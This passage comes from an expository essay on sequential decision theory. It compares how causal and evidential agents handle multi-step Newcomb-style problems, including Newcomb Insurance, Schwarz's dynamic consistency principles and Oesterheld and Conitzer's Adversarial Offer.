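| Newcomb with Looking | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
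| Toxoplasmosis | Leaves the kitten | Leaves the kitten | Pets the kitten |
| Sequential Toxoplasmosis | Doctor, leaves any kitten | No doctor, leaves any kitten | Doctor, pets any kitten |

The contract in the second problem penalises taking both boxes, and the agent can sign it before the predictor makes its forecast. In the third problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent avoids looking because it would then take both boxes, whatever it saw. The policy-evidential agent values both not looking and "look, then take one box regardless" at $990,000. But its later self would not carry out the second policy, so the time-consistency requirement excludes that policy.

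Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by "whether you win". They fault CDT for its choices in the Newcomb problems and EDT for leaving the kitten alone, and they conclude that neither theory is the final answer. But they compare different things in the two cases. One-boxers win in that they end up richer on average than two-boxers. In the one-step toxoplasmosis problem, agents that leave the kitten alone also do better on average, with −2 against −7 for those that pet it. Petting wins only in that it adds 1 to whatever a given agent would otherwise have had, and taking both boxes likewise adds $1,000. EDT therefore wins both problems if we compare average outcomes, and CDT wins both if we compare what an action adds for a given agent.

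### What belongs in the hidden state

The causal agent's values depend on what the modeller includes in the hidden state s. Suppose we merge all the hidden states of any model into one, keeping the same probabilities for each act and percept given the history. Both evidential agents choose as before, because their values depend only on those probabilities. The causal agent's act can no longer be evidence about the hidden state, so its values become the same as the action-evidential agent's.

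For Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the merged model includes only the fact that a million follows the choice of one box 99% of the time, so a causal agent using this model takes one box. The merged and original models fit every possible record of acts and percepts equally well, and differ only in whether the contents were fixed before the choice. Everitt and colleagues let the modeller choose between them and describe the lack of a general principle for choosing as an open problem. An agent that builds its own model from experience has to solve this problem without a modeller's help.

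### Proposition 7

Since EDT has two sequential versions, one might expect CDT to have two as well, one intervening on the next act and the other on the whole policy. Everitt and colleagues' Proposition 7 states that the two interventions give the same forecast:

P(eₜ given h, do(policy from step t to m)) = P(eₜ given h, do(aₜ))

where aₜ is the policy's act after history h. To prove it, they write the left-hand side as a sum over hidden states and over all the percepts after eₜ. Intervening on the policy deletes the factor for every act from step t onward. Each term in the sum is then P(s given h) multiplied by one factor for each percept. The possible values of the last percept have probabilities that add up to 1, given everything before it, so summing over them removes its factor. The same step removes the factor for the percept before it, and so on back to eₜ. What remains is

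Σₛ P(s given h) × P(eₜ given s, h, aₜ)

which is the forecast for intervening on the next act alone. An intervention at a later step cannot influence an earlier percept, and because it is an intervention it carries no news about that percept either.

From this Everitt and colleagues conclude that there is only one natural way to extend CDT to sequences. But the proposition covers only the next percept, and an agent planning several steps ahead has to forecast later ones too. Suppose the agent has performed a₁ and received e₁ and must now forecast e₂. The two procedures weight each hidden state as follows, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1:

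- Recursive value function: P(s) × P(a₁ given s) × P(e₁ given s, a₁)
- Intervention on the whole policy: P(s) × P(e₁ given s, a₁)

In the recursion, the agent treats a₁ as an intervention when it forecasts e₁, but conditions on a₁ as part of its history when it forecasts e₂. The extra factor is the evidence that a₁ provides about the hidden state.

### A payoff that arrives one step late

Newcomb's problem shows how much this factor can matter. Let the agent choose its boxes at step 1 and receive only a blank receipt. At step 2 it performs an idle act that reveals nothing about the contents, and then the money arrives. The million is there with probability one half, and the predictor is 99% accurate. After the agent has taken one box, its model gives the million a probability of

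(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

After it has taken both, the same calculation gives 0.01. The recursion uses these probabilities to value the payout at step 2, and it passes the results back to step 1 unchanged, since the receipt is worth nothing:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

If the agent instead keeps its step-1 beliefs about the boxes' contents throughout, it assigns the usual causal values of $500,000 to taking one box and $501,000 to taking both.

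| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion, payout at once | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Recursion, payout one step late | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervention on the whole policy, either timing | $500,000 | $501,000 |

(The paper's appendix prints $500,500 for taking both boxes in the one-step problem, but the sum comes to $501,000.)

So the agent takes both boxes if it will see the money immediately, and one box if it has to wait a moment. Given the choice beforehand, it would pay up to $489,000 to delay the payout, even if the predictor had already filled the box. The agent doesn't need to start with even odds on whether the box is empty. When the money comes late, an agent that starts out 99% sure the box is empty still values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at about $1,100.

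The delay has the same effect in the toxoplasmosis problem, where readers who favour one-boxing may find it less welcome. Suppose the pleasure of petting the kitten comes at once and the parasite's symptoms come a step later. Without the delay, the causal agent values petting the kitten at −4 and leaving it alone at −5. With the delay, the recursion gives −7 and −2, the same values as EDT, so the causal agent also leaves the kitten alone because petting it would be evidence of infection.

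These figures follow from the published definitions, but Everitt and colleagues do not discuss a case like this, and there seems to be no published discussion of one elsewhere. Their sequential examples could not have exposed the problem. In each example, the model gives each option in the first choice (whether to look, to sign or to see the doctor) the same probability in both hidden states, so the factor P(a₁ given s) cancels out. The acts that do carry evidence come last, and their payoffs follow immediately.

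Later work describes the causal option differently. Meulemans and colleagues refer readers to the 2015 paper for details, but their causal agent never updates on its own acts, so it would value the delayed payout at $500,000 and $501,000. Wyeth and Hutter compare two ways for an agent to weigh hypotheses about its world. In the first, a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's acts well, while in the second it gains weight only for predicting the percepts that followed those acts. They remark that the second seems to give some weight to both theories while updating by the standards of CDT. A single hypothesis can, after all, include a link between an act and a percept without specifying the link's source, as the merged model of Newcomb's problem does.

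### Whose beliefs should the plan use?

The recursion's $990,000 is a sensible value for the payout once the agent has taken one box and is waiting for its money. At that point it should be 99% confident that the million is coming, because 99% of agents in that position receive it. Few causalists would object, since CDT restricts what an agent may infer from an act it is still choosing but lets it learn from acts it has already performed. The difficulty is that the planner at step 1 and its later self will value the same payout differently.

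The recursion makes the planner adopt its later self's valuation, so the two cannot disagree about what to do. V(h, a) is an average of the values V(hae), with weights that do not depend on any later act. The continuation that the later self ranks highest is therefore also best by the planner's standards, which makes the agent dynamically consistent. The policy-evidential agent has no such guarantee, because its weights depend on the rest of the plan. However, the recursion also treats the agent's own act as evidence about the hidden state whenever the results take more than one step to arrive, so the agent follows causal decision theory only with respect to the next percept.

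If the planner keeps its own beliefs, it reaches the causal verdict but may find that its later self values the plan differently. Suppose a dealer will offer $600,000 at step 2 for the unopened box, but only to an agent that took one box. The planner values taking one box and selling it at $600,000, taking one and keeping it at $500,000, and taking both at $501,000, so its best plan is to take one box and sell it. But the later self will value the box at $990,000 and refuse the offer. A sophisticated agent foresees the refusal and takes both boxes, even though it values this $99,000 less than taking one box and selling it. Newcomb Insurance depends on a similar disagreement.

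The conflict also disappears if the later self ignores what its past acts reveal. It would still think the million only 50% likely, so it would sell the box for $600,000 and complete the plan. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Everitt and Hutter from the 2015 paper, argues for treating past acts this way. It concerns systems that learn to act by imitating an expert. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A system that has learned only to predict the expert picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its choice, it becomes certain that the prize is inside, because the expert would have picked that box only if it were. Treating the choice as an intervention drops the factor P(a given s) and gives the correct probability of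 one half.

Ortega and colleagues also tested the difference on a machine with five levers. The best lever paid off 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert chose the best one 60% of the time. They ran an imitator three times with each treatment of its past choices, for twenty rounds per run. When it conditioned on those choices, it mistook its own guesses for expert advice and tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs it settled on a bad lever. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best lever by the end of every run. Three runs per treatment are only an illustration.

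The imitator's choices carry no information about the prize, because the correlation in its model comes from an expert who knew something the imitator doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied the agent itself, so the agent's choice is evidence about the box. A later self that ignored this evidence would accept $600,000 for a box worth $990,000 on average. Whether the agent should ignore its past acts therefore depends on whom the factor P(a given s) describes. The agent should drop the factor if it describes someone the agent is copying. But if it describes the agent accurately, as Everitt and colleagues assume, then after dropping it the later self follows the plan only because it is worse informed.

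### Consistency over a series of interventions

In a related result from economics, Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show how to recover an agent's beliefs about cause and effect from its preferences among interventions. If those preferences satisfy five axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility, given some causal model and some probabilities for the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Their theorem covers only single-step decisions, but they also describe what they expect to happen when an agent intervenes several times.

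They expect such an agent to be dynamically consistent over a series of primitive interventions, which simply set variables to chosen values. If it prefers setting both Y and Z to 1 over setting Y to 1 and Z to 0, it will still prefer setting Z to 1 after it has set Y to 1. The order of the interventions makes no difference, because either order produces the same model. This consistency depends on the agent learning nothing from its own interventions. Setting Y doesn't change the probabilities of the background factors, so the agent makes its second choice with the same beliefs as its first. The box-seller that ignores its past acts is consistent for the same reason.

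Halpern and Piermont do not expect this to hold for every intervention. Some are conditional, such as "if the account holds less than $100, deposit $50", and an earlier step that empties the account can change whether the condition is met. Any policy that responds to what the agent observes consists of conditional steps. The guarantee they expect therefore covers an agent that fixes all its successor's acts in advance, but may not cover one that lets its successor react to events.

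They expect an agent to be even less consistent if it evaluates its acts by looking at the nearest possible worlds, as Lewis and Stalnaker suggest. Which worlds are nearest depends on the starting point, and each act moves the agent to a new starting point. The nearest world in which the agent performs two acts may therefore differ from the world it reaches by supposing the acts one at a time. Similarly, someone who travels to the nearest town with a station, and from there to the nearest town with a hospital, may end up in a town without a station instead of the nearest town with both. The agent could then disagree with its later self about a plan even if neither had learned anything from the acts already performed.

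## Why can the best plan differ from the choices the agent will make?

The worker abandons her plan because her desires change between January and December. In Newcomb Insurance, a problem from Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the agent wants the same thing throughout, learns nothing surprising between its two choices, and reasons well at each. Yet if it follows CDT, it makes a pair of choices that leaves it worse off than another pair would have, whatever the predictor did.

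### Newcomb Insurance

This time the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take that box alone, and nothing otherwise. After choosing its boxes, but before anyone opens them, the agent must bet on the forecast. If it backs the forecast, it wins $25 if the forecast was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. If it bets against the forecast, it wins $75 if the forecast was wrong and loses $25 if it was right. The agent is almost certain that the predictor foresaw its choice. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, works out the totals:

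| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, back the forecast | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against it | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, back the forecast | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet against it | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent solves the bet first. Backing the forecast is better whenever the agent is more than 75% confident that the forecast was right, so it will back the forecast whichever boxes it has taken. It then returns to the choice of boxes. If q is its probability that the predictor forecast one box, the two options are worth:

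- One box: 125q − 75(1 − q) = 200q − 75
- Both boxes: 25

Taking one box is better when q is above one half. But q rises with the agent's confidence that it will take one box, so whichever choice the agent is sure of making looks better to it, as in the Nice Demon problem. CDT therefore seems to allow the agent to take either one box or both, as long as it backs the forecast afterwards.

Judged by the table, both of these pairs of choices are bad, because for each there is another pair that pays $50 more whatever the forecast was. Taking both boxes and betting against the forecast pays more than taking one box and betting on the forecast, and taking one box and betting against the forecast pays more than taking both boxes and betting on it. The agent can work this out before it starts.

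Ahmed uses Newcomb Insurance against the simplest argument for taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, which is that a one-boxer could have had another $1,000. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book, states the principle behind that argument: an option is irrational if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would have left it better off in its situation. Ahmed holds that anyone who accepts this could-have-done-better principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences, so that it is irrational to make a series of choices while knowing that some identifiable alternative series would have turned out better. CDT recommends such a series in Newcomb Insurance. Ahmed concludes that causalists must give up the sequential principle, and that this leaves the original one "completely unmotivated".

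Evidential agents do no better by this test. With a nearly perfect predictor, EDT recommends taking one box and betting that the prediction was right, for an expected $125, but another pair of choices in the table pays more in both columns. However, evidentialists never accepted the could-have-done-better principle, and Ahmed is disputing causalists' right to use it.

### Control over the present act

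Schwarz replies that the principle for single choices rests on the idea that an agent should make the most of its situation, and that this idea does not support the principle for sequences. At any moment the agent controls only its present act. An agent about to take one box may notice that it would get $175 by taking both and then betting against the forecast. But if it took both, it would still bet on the forecast afterwards and end up with $25. By the time it reaches the bet, it can no longer change which boxes it took, so it never has a chance to switch to the better pair of choices.

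Schwarz therefore thinks an agent should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about, and nobody infers that either made a mistake. Weirich's reply to Ahmed is similar. He distinguishes an agent's direct control over its present options from its indirect control over a sequence, and holds that a sequence is rational if each directly controlled choice in it is rational.

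An agent that has taken one box has no reason to wish it had taken both. If it had taken both, it would now be betting on the forecast and would end up with $25. Schwarz calls it loose talk for the agent to think, "I should have taken both, because then I could bet against the forecast now and make $175."

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, makes the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma exact. He changes the amounts so that the agent's own choices may guarantee it a loss. The transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $50 if the predictor forecast one box and a debt of $50 if she forecast two. The bets are unchanged. Taking one box and betting against the forecast guarantees a gain of $25, while taking both boxes and betting on the forecast guarantees a loss of $15.

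Suppose that the agent starts by thinking the two forecasts equally likely, and that the predictor is 90% reliable. Spencer treats the agent before and after its choice of boxes as two players, each of whom values the four pairs by its own probabilities. The earlier self's value comes first in each cell:

| | Back the forecast | Bet against it |
|---|---|---|
| One box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

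The earlier self does better by taking both boxes and the later self by backing the forecast, whatever the other does. So they end up with −15 each, when they could have had 25 each. Spencer rejects CDT on other grounds, but he finds neither choice irrational.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner cares about his own sentence, but here both selves want the same agent to have as much money as possible. Gallow defends causalists who make dominated series of choices by calling the result an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Schwarz objects in *More troublesome sequential choices* that no such tragedy can arise among people who all care only about the total good.

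In Spencer's game, the two selves disagree because they have different beliefs. The earlier self thinks the forecasts are equally likely, while the later self has seen which boxes it took and is 90% sure that the forecast matched. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed blames CDT for letting the agent use an act as evidence about the past only after performing it. He concludes that CDT is wrong because this restriction makes guaranteed losses possible.

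However, the difference in belief does not last until the agent acts, if it deliberates to the end. Once the earlier self is sure of taking both boxes, it too is 90% sure that the predictor forecast two. It then values the four pairs as follows:

| | Back the forecast | Bet against it |
|---|---|---|
| One box | −105 | 25 |
| Both boxes | −15 | −45 |

The later self will agree with every number in this table, and both selves would like the agent to take one box and bet against the forecast. The agent still can't get the $25. If it took one box, its later self would see this as evidence that the predictor had forecast one box, and would bet on the forecast. The earlier self, which thinks the predictor forecast two, expects this to cost $105.

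The sure loss depends on what the later self would infer from an act the agent won't perform. If the later self would regard taking one box as a slip that the predictor failed to foresee, it would bet against the forecast. Taking one box would then be worth $25, and CDT would recommend it over a loss of $15. Schwarz raises the same doubt about Psycho Insurance, a companion case in which Ahmed argues that CDT leads to a certain loss.

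Best-equilibrium CDT, which allows only the best of the ratifiable options, avoids the loss in any case. An agent sure of taking one box in Spencer's problem expects $55, so the theory requires it to take one box. The agent still violates the sequential principle, because taking both boxes and betting against the forecast would pay $60 more in either state.

A predictable loss in one problem is only a weak reason to prefer one decision theory over another. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a problem with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and remarks that almost any two theories will each do better than the other in some problem.

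### One decision or two?

Schwarz thinks that a puzzle remains even if his reply to Ahmed is right. An agent that has made up its mind to take one box gains no new information about the world before it bets, and its desires stay the same. So the agent, it seems, might as well make both choices at once, say by marking on a form which boxes it wants and which way it bets. Yet CDT recommends different choices on the form than it does when the agent chooses one step at a time.

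None of the four answers is ratifiable. An agent sure of writing "one box, back the forecast" is sure that the opaque box is full, so it would do better by writing "both boxes, bet against it" for $175, which it is now free to do. But an agent sure of writing that expects to lose $25, and would rather write "one box, bet against it" for a guaranteed $75. If it were sure of writing that, it would think the opaque box full and again prefer "both boxes, bet against it" for $175. The fourth answer, "both boxes, back the forecast", pays only $25, less than the guaranteed $75.

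The only equilibrium is a state of indecision. Schwarz considers two kinds of predictor:

- If the predictor can foresee that the agent will be undecided, but not what it will end up writing, her forecast is a guess. The agent settles on betting against the forecast and stays evenly undecided about the boxes.
- If she can foresee what it will end up writing, the agent settles on backing the forecast and stays evenly undecided about the boxes.

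Either state is worth $75. With either kind of predictor, an agent that follows best-equilibrium CDT and makes the two choices separately will take one box and back the forecast, for a payoff of $125.

Schwarz treats the form and the sequence as different problems, because the agent controls both acts when it fills in the form but only one at a time in the sequence. A table of plans misdescribes the situation of an agent that can't choose a plan. This position is consistent, but it depends heavily on where one decision ends and the next begins. If an agent could settle its bet while choosing its boxes, by forming an intention that it won't reconsider, it would in effect be filling in the form. Defenders of resolute choice think rational agents can do this, whereas Schwarz's reply to Ahmed assumes they can't.

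### Four principles of dynamic consistency

A "dynamic inconsistency" in CDT can mean several things. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes four principles, all for ideally rational agents whose desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant between choices. He calls a plan choosable if the agent could rationally pick it in a single decision among plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally choose each act in the plan when the time came.

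- DC1: If a plan is choosable, it is implementable.
- DC2: If a plan has the highest expected utility, each of its acts has the highest expected utility after the agent has performed the earlier ones.
- DC3: If a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable after the agent has carried out the earlier part.
- DC4: If a plan has the highest expected utility for an agent sure of following it, then each of its acts also does, for an agent sure of following the plan that has performed the earlier acts.

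Whether they hold depends partly on the version of CDT.

| | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| DC1 | Holds if the agent can foresee its later choices | Fails |
| DC2 | Fails | Fails |
| DC3 | Holds | Fails |
| DC4 | Holds if the agent can foresee its later choices | Holds if the agent can foresee its later choices |

Ahmed's sequential principle is close to the converse of DC1, since it implies that any plan an agent could rationally carry out is also the best plan.

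DC2 fails because a plan may look best only to an agent that doesn't expect to follow it. In Newcomb Insurance, an agent sure of taking one box rates taking both and betting that the forecast was wrong as the best plan. If it then takes both, it stops believing that the predictor forecast one box, so the bet no longer looks good. Few causalists will mind giving up DC2, since a plan like this is a poor guide to action.

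The central result is a lemma about plans that pass the test of ratifiability. If a plan P is best for an agent sure of following P, then the rest of P stays best for that agent among the ways of continuing. Take a plan with two acts, A₁ and A₂, and let B₂ be any other act available at the second step. Write U_P(X) for the causal expected utility of X to an agent sure of following P. The proof has three steps:

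1. P is the best plan for an agent sure of P, so U_P(A₁ and A₂) ≥ U_P(A₁ and B₂).
2. When the agent supposes a different second act, it does not revise its belief that the first act was A₁, because CDT bars backtracking. Supposing B₂ is therefore the same as supposing A₁ and B₂ together, so U_P(B₂) = U_P(A₁ and B₂). Likewise U_P(A₂) = U_P(A₁ and A₂).
3. Therefore U_P(A₂) ≥ U_P(B₂).

If an agent updates on its own acts in the usual way, then once it has performed A₁ and become sure of A₂, it has the same beliefs as an agent that was sure of P from the start. So A₂ is ratifiable at the second step. Permissive CDT requires only this, so DC3 holds for permissive CDT.

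Best-equilibrium CDT asks for more, since A₂ must also be the best of the ratifiable acts. Schwarz's Two Buttons shows that it may not be. An agent can press or leave button 1, and then press or leave button 2. A predictor whom the agent is certain to be right has forecast both choices and wired the buttons to pay as follows:

| | Forecast: only button 1 | Any other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
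| Press only button 1 | $12 | $0 |
| Press only button 2 | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

The only ratifiable plan is to press both buttons, for $10. An agent sure of pressing only button 1 would expect $12, but it would then prefer to press neither and collect $15. Once the agent has pressed button 1, it can no longer press neither, so it can be sure of leaving button 2 alone and expect $12, with no better option available. Since $12 is more than $10, best-equilibrium CDT now requires it to leave button 2 alone, which means abandoning the only plan it could have chosen at the start.

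The lemma isn't enough to prove DC4, because it compares ways of completing the plan, while an agent at a choice point picks one act and leaves the rest to its later self. Schwarz first proved DC4 using two assumptions. One is that the agent always knows what its later self would do after each act now available. The other is that an agent sure it will do A₁ and then A₂ is also sure that it would do A₂ if it did A₁. He thought DC4 was plausible without these assumptions, but then found a counterexample, described in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*.

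In a case called Middle Knowledge, an agent can go through the left door and take $7, or go through the right door and take one of two opaque boxes, black or white. A psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take if it went right, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. The agent is sure it will go left, and has no idea which box it would have taken. The plans "go right and take the black box" and "go right and take the white box" are each worth $5 to the agent, because each box has an even chance of holding the $10, so going left is the best plan. But going right, without specifying a box, is worth $10, because the money is in whichever box the agent would take.

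The best plan can begin with a mistake, even when the agent is sure of following it. Permissive CDT also violates DC1 here, since it allows the agent to choose the plan of going left but not to take the left-hand door. Best-equilibrium CDT does not violate DC1, because an agent sure of going right and taking the black box expects $10, so going left was never the best ratifiable plan. Schwarz wonders whether the same is true of every counterexample to DC4. He also suggests counting "go right" as a plan without specifying a box, as a repair. One of his readers compares the case to the distinction in game theory between strategies that are best replies as a whole and strategies that remain best replies from every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

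These results assume that no relevant news arrives between choices, but it isn't obvious what counts as news. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow proposes that the assumption should exclude only unexpected news, since an agent always expects to learn what it has done. On that reading, his three-box problem Utility Cycle appears to violate DC3, as Schwarz accepts. The difficulty may not be unique to CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions critics use to show that CDT and EDT are inconsistent also make every theory that meets two attractive conditions inconsistent.

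### When less control pays

Schwarz's counterexample to DC1 adds one option to Newcomb Insurance. Besides taking one box or both, the agent can toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor foresees whether the agent will toss the coin but not how it will land, so her forecast for an agent that tosses it is right only half the time. Averaging over the coin, the new plans pay:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
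|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, back the forecast | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet against it | $125 | $25 |

Now one plan is ratifiable, which is to toss the coin and bet against the forecast. An agent sure of following this plan would see no better one. The plan is worth $75, since the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. But if the agent makes its choices one at a time, best-equilibrium CDT requires it to take one box and then bet with the forecast. The only choosable plan is therefore not implementable, so DC1 fails. Permissive CDT allows the agent to carry out the plan but doesn't require it.

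The agent that chooses one act at a time expects $125, while the agent that chooses a plan expects $75. This is odd, because one would expect extra control to help, or at least do no harm. It does no harm if the contents of the opaque box are held fixed. If the box is full, tossing the coin and betting against the forecast is worth $125, the same as taking one box and betting on the forecast. If the box is empty, the coin plan is worth $25 and the separate choices lose $75.

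The extra control costs the agent money because it changes what the predictor puts in the box. An agent that can't control its later bet has no reason to switch from one box to both, since it would then bet on the forecast and get $25. The predictor foresees this and puts in the $100. An agent that controls both acts can't settle on taking one box, because it would see that it could take both and bet against the forecast for $175, and the predictor foresees this too. Schwarz compares this to the original Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gives the better options to evidential agents. In the coin problem, the predictor also gives them to causal agents that can't control their later acts.

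Schwarz adds that an agent with the power to bind its later bet should not use that power. But an agent that has the power and merely intends not to use it won't get the $125. Once it is sure of taking one box unbound, it believes that the box is full, and by CDT it should then take both boxes and bind itself to bet against the forecast. To get the $125, it must lack the power, and the predictor must know this. A CDT agent would therefore pay up to $50 to give up the power before the predictor makes her forecast.

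Schwarz concludes that, leaving aside cases like Middle Knowledge, whenever best-equilibrium CDT violates DC1, control over the whole sequence is a sign that the agent has been given worse options. A variant of Two Buttons suggests that this is too strong. Suppose that pressing only button 1 pays $13 instead of $12 when the predictor has forecast it, and that the predictor is very reliable but not perfect. (In the original, pressing button 2 and leaving it alone tie at $12 for an agent sure of this forecast, so the example would fail if the agent doubted the predictor even slightly.) An agent choosing among plans still presses both buttons and gets about $10.

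An agent choosing one act at a time has to predict what it will do about button 2. If it presses button 1 and trusts that the predictor foresaw this, it will follow best-equilibrium CDT and leave button 2 alone, for $13. If it doesn't press button 1, it will also leave button 2 alone, because pressing it could only cost $3. So its first choice is between pressing only button 1 and pressing neither. If x is its probability that the predictor forecast "only button 1", pressing only button 1 is worth $13x and pressing neither is worth $15x. It therefore presses neither, which the predictor almost certainly foresaw, and gets close to nothing.

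This agent had the same opportunities as the one that chose a plan, because the predictor wires the buttons identically for "both" and for "neither". It does worse only because its later self would not press button 2. Even after the predictor has wired the buttons, the agent would pay almost $10 to remove its later self's choice about button 2.

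## Will the agent pay to avoid its own later choice?

An agent facing Two Buttons would pay to prevent its later self from making a decision, but that case requires intricate payoffs and a particular version of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) get a similar result from an ordinary sale in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and she put $3 in each box that she expected him to leave. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, whatever he does. The buyer wants to maximize the money he expects to get, and he has no coin or other source of chance that she can't foresee.

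| | Forecast: B1 | Forecast: B2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the $3, so his expected loss is $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Under EDT, he should therefore buy neither.

CDT uses his probabilities for the forecast without updating them on the act he is considering. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller forecast B1, B2 and neither. B1 holds money unless she forecast B1, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. Likewise, B2's chance is p₀ + p₁. The two chances add up to

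2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full. That box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1, a gain of $0.50. Declining is worth nothing, so CDT tells him to buy a box whatever he believes about the forecast.

Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth only $0.75 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this sale is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers end up with less than one-boxers but never hand money to anyone. In the sale, the buyer could have kept his dollar, and anyone able to predict him has a reason to make him the offer.

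A causalist can answer that declining looks foolish too. If the buyer declines, each box is at least 75% likely to hold $3, so he has turned down the chance to pay $1 for a box worth at least $2.25 on average. As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has given the better options to people who don't take them, though the decliner still loses no money.

### Paying to opt out

Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel it for $0.20. She has made no forecast about this offer, and the buyer can't bind himself on Monday to do anything in particular on Tuesday. If he follows CDT and knows that he will still follow it on Tuesday, he reasons as follows:

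1. If he refuses to pay, he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which.
2. Tuesday's purchase is not one of the acts he is choosing between now. He therefore treats it like any other uncertain event, and takes account of its connection with the forecast.
3. Whichever box he buys will hold $3 with probability 0.25, so refusing to pay is worth −$0.25.
4. Cancelling costs $0.20, which is less, so he pays.

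He has now lost $0.20 for certain, when refusing both offers would have cost him nothing. A series of offers that leads an agent to a certain loss in this way is a diachronic Dutch book.

On Monday, the buyer can consistently believe that each box has at least a 50% chance of being full and that he will probably pick an empty one. Under CDT, he uses the second belief on Monday to value the next day's sale, but on Tuesday he uses only the first to value the boxes.

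The trouble comes from the Tuesday choice, so an agent that followed EDT on Monday but knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. So would an agent that had left the Tuesday purchase to a program running CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer also considered letting the buyer return the box for a small fee after the sale. That scheme may fail because a buyer who foresees returning the box may not buy it, so they put the extra offer before the sale.

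### What the chooser disregards

A CDT agent also changes its mind in Newcomb's problem. It would pay to commit itself to taking one box before the predictor examines the agent, but if it hasn't committed, it takes both afterwards. Causalists can explain the change, because the agent can no longer influence the box's contents. A similar explanation applies to evidential agents that commit to one box before they look inside but would otherwise take both afterwards, since their choice is no longer evidence about contents they have seen.

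The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so the buyer has no influence over them on Monday or Tuesday, and he learns nothing about them between the two days. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that his two valuations differ only because CDT treats a present choice differently from past and future ones.

Ahmed blames such losses on the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, which makes the connections any observer can see between an act and the past irrelevant or invisible. On Monday the buyer, like any observer, sees that he will probably buy an empty box. On Tuesday, while he is choosing, he sets aside the connection between his choice and the past. A causalist can reply that a chooser is in a special position, because only he can settle which box he buys. Even so, the buyer on Monday knows how he will reason on Tuesday and would pay to stop himself.

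Causalists could compare the agent's earlier and later selves in Newcomb Insurance to two prisoners who each defect for good reasons, but that comparison helps less in a case of Spencer's. An agent must enter one of two rooms. The first contains $35. The second contains an envelope with $40 and two opaque boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them, and the agent may take either the envelope or one box. If a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take A, the $100 is all in B, and if she forecast B, it is all in A. If she forecast the envelope, each box holds $50.

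In the second room, the causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and a CDT agent never takes the $40 envelope. If the predictor is almost perfect, the agent nearly always gets an empty box. The agent foresees this, so it chooses the first room and collects $35, although it could have entered the second room and taken the $40.

Now suppose the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to hold the money. It values each combination of acts the same before choosing a room and after entering the second one: $50 for entering and taking either box, $40 for entering and taking the envelope, and $35 for the first room. The earlier and later selves agree that every combination through the second room is better than the first room, so the agent doesn't stay out because of a conflict between them. The buyer is in a similar position, since on both days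 he can value "refuse to pay, then buy B1" at $0.50 or more.

Spencer accepts that the agent's choice of room is sensible protection against the choice it would make in the other one, but he thinks it is a mistake to be an agent that needs this protection. He argues from the principle that a perfectly rational agent always prefers facing a choice where some option is sure to pay a given amount to facing one where every option pays some smaller amount. To keep CDT, a causalist must either reject this principle, and so accept that perfectly rational agents sometimes have to guard against their own rational choices, or find a version of CDT on which the agent takes the envelope.

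### Psycho Insurance

Ahmed's own example of a sure loss resembles Newcomb Insurance. An agent may press a button or not. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would press, and pays $1 if she forecast that it wouldn't. The agent may then bet that the forecast was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

| | Forecast: press | Forecast: leave |
|---|---|---|
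| Press, bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
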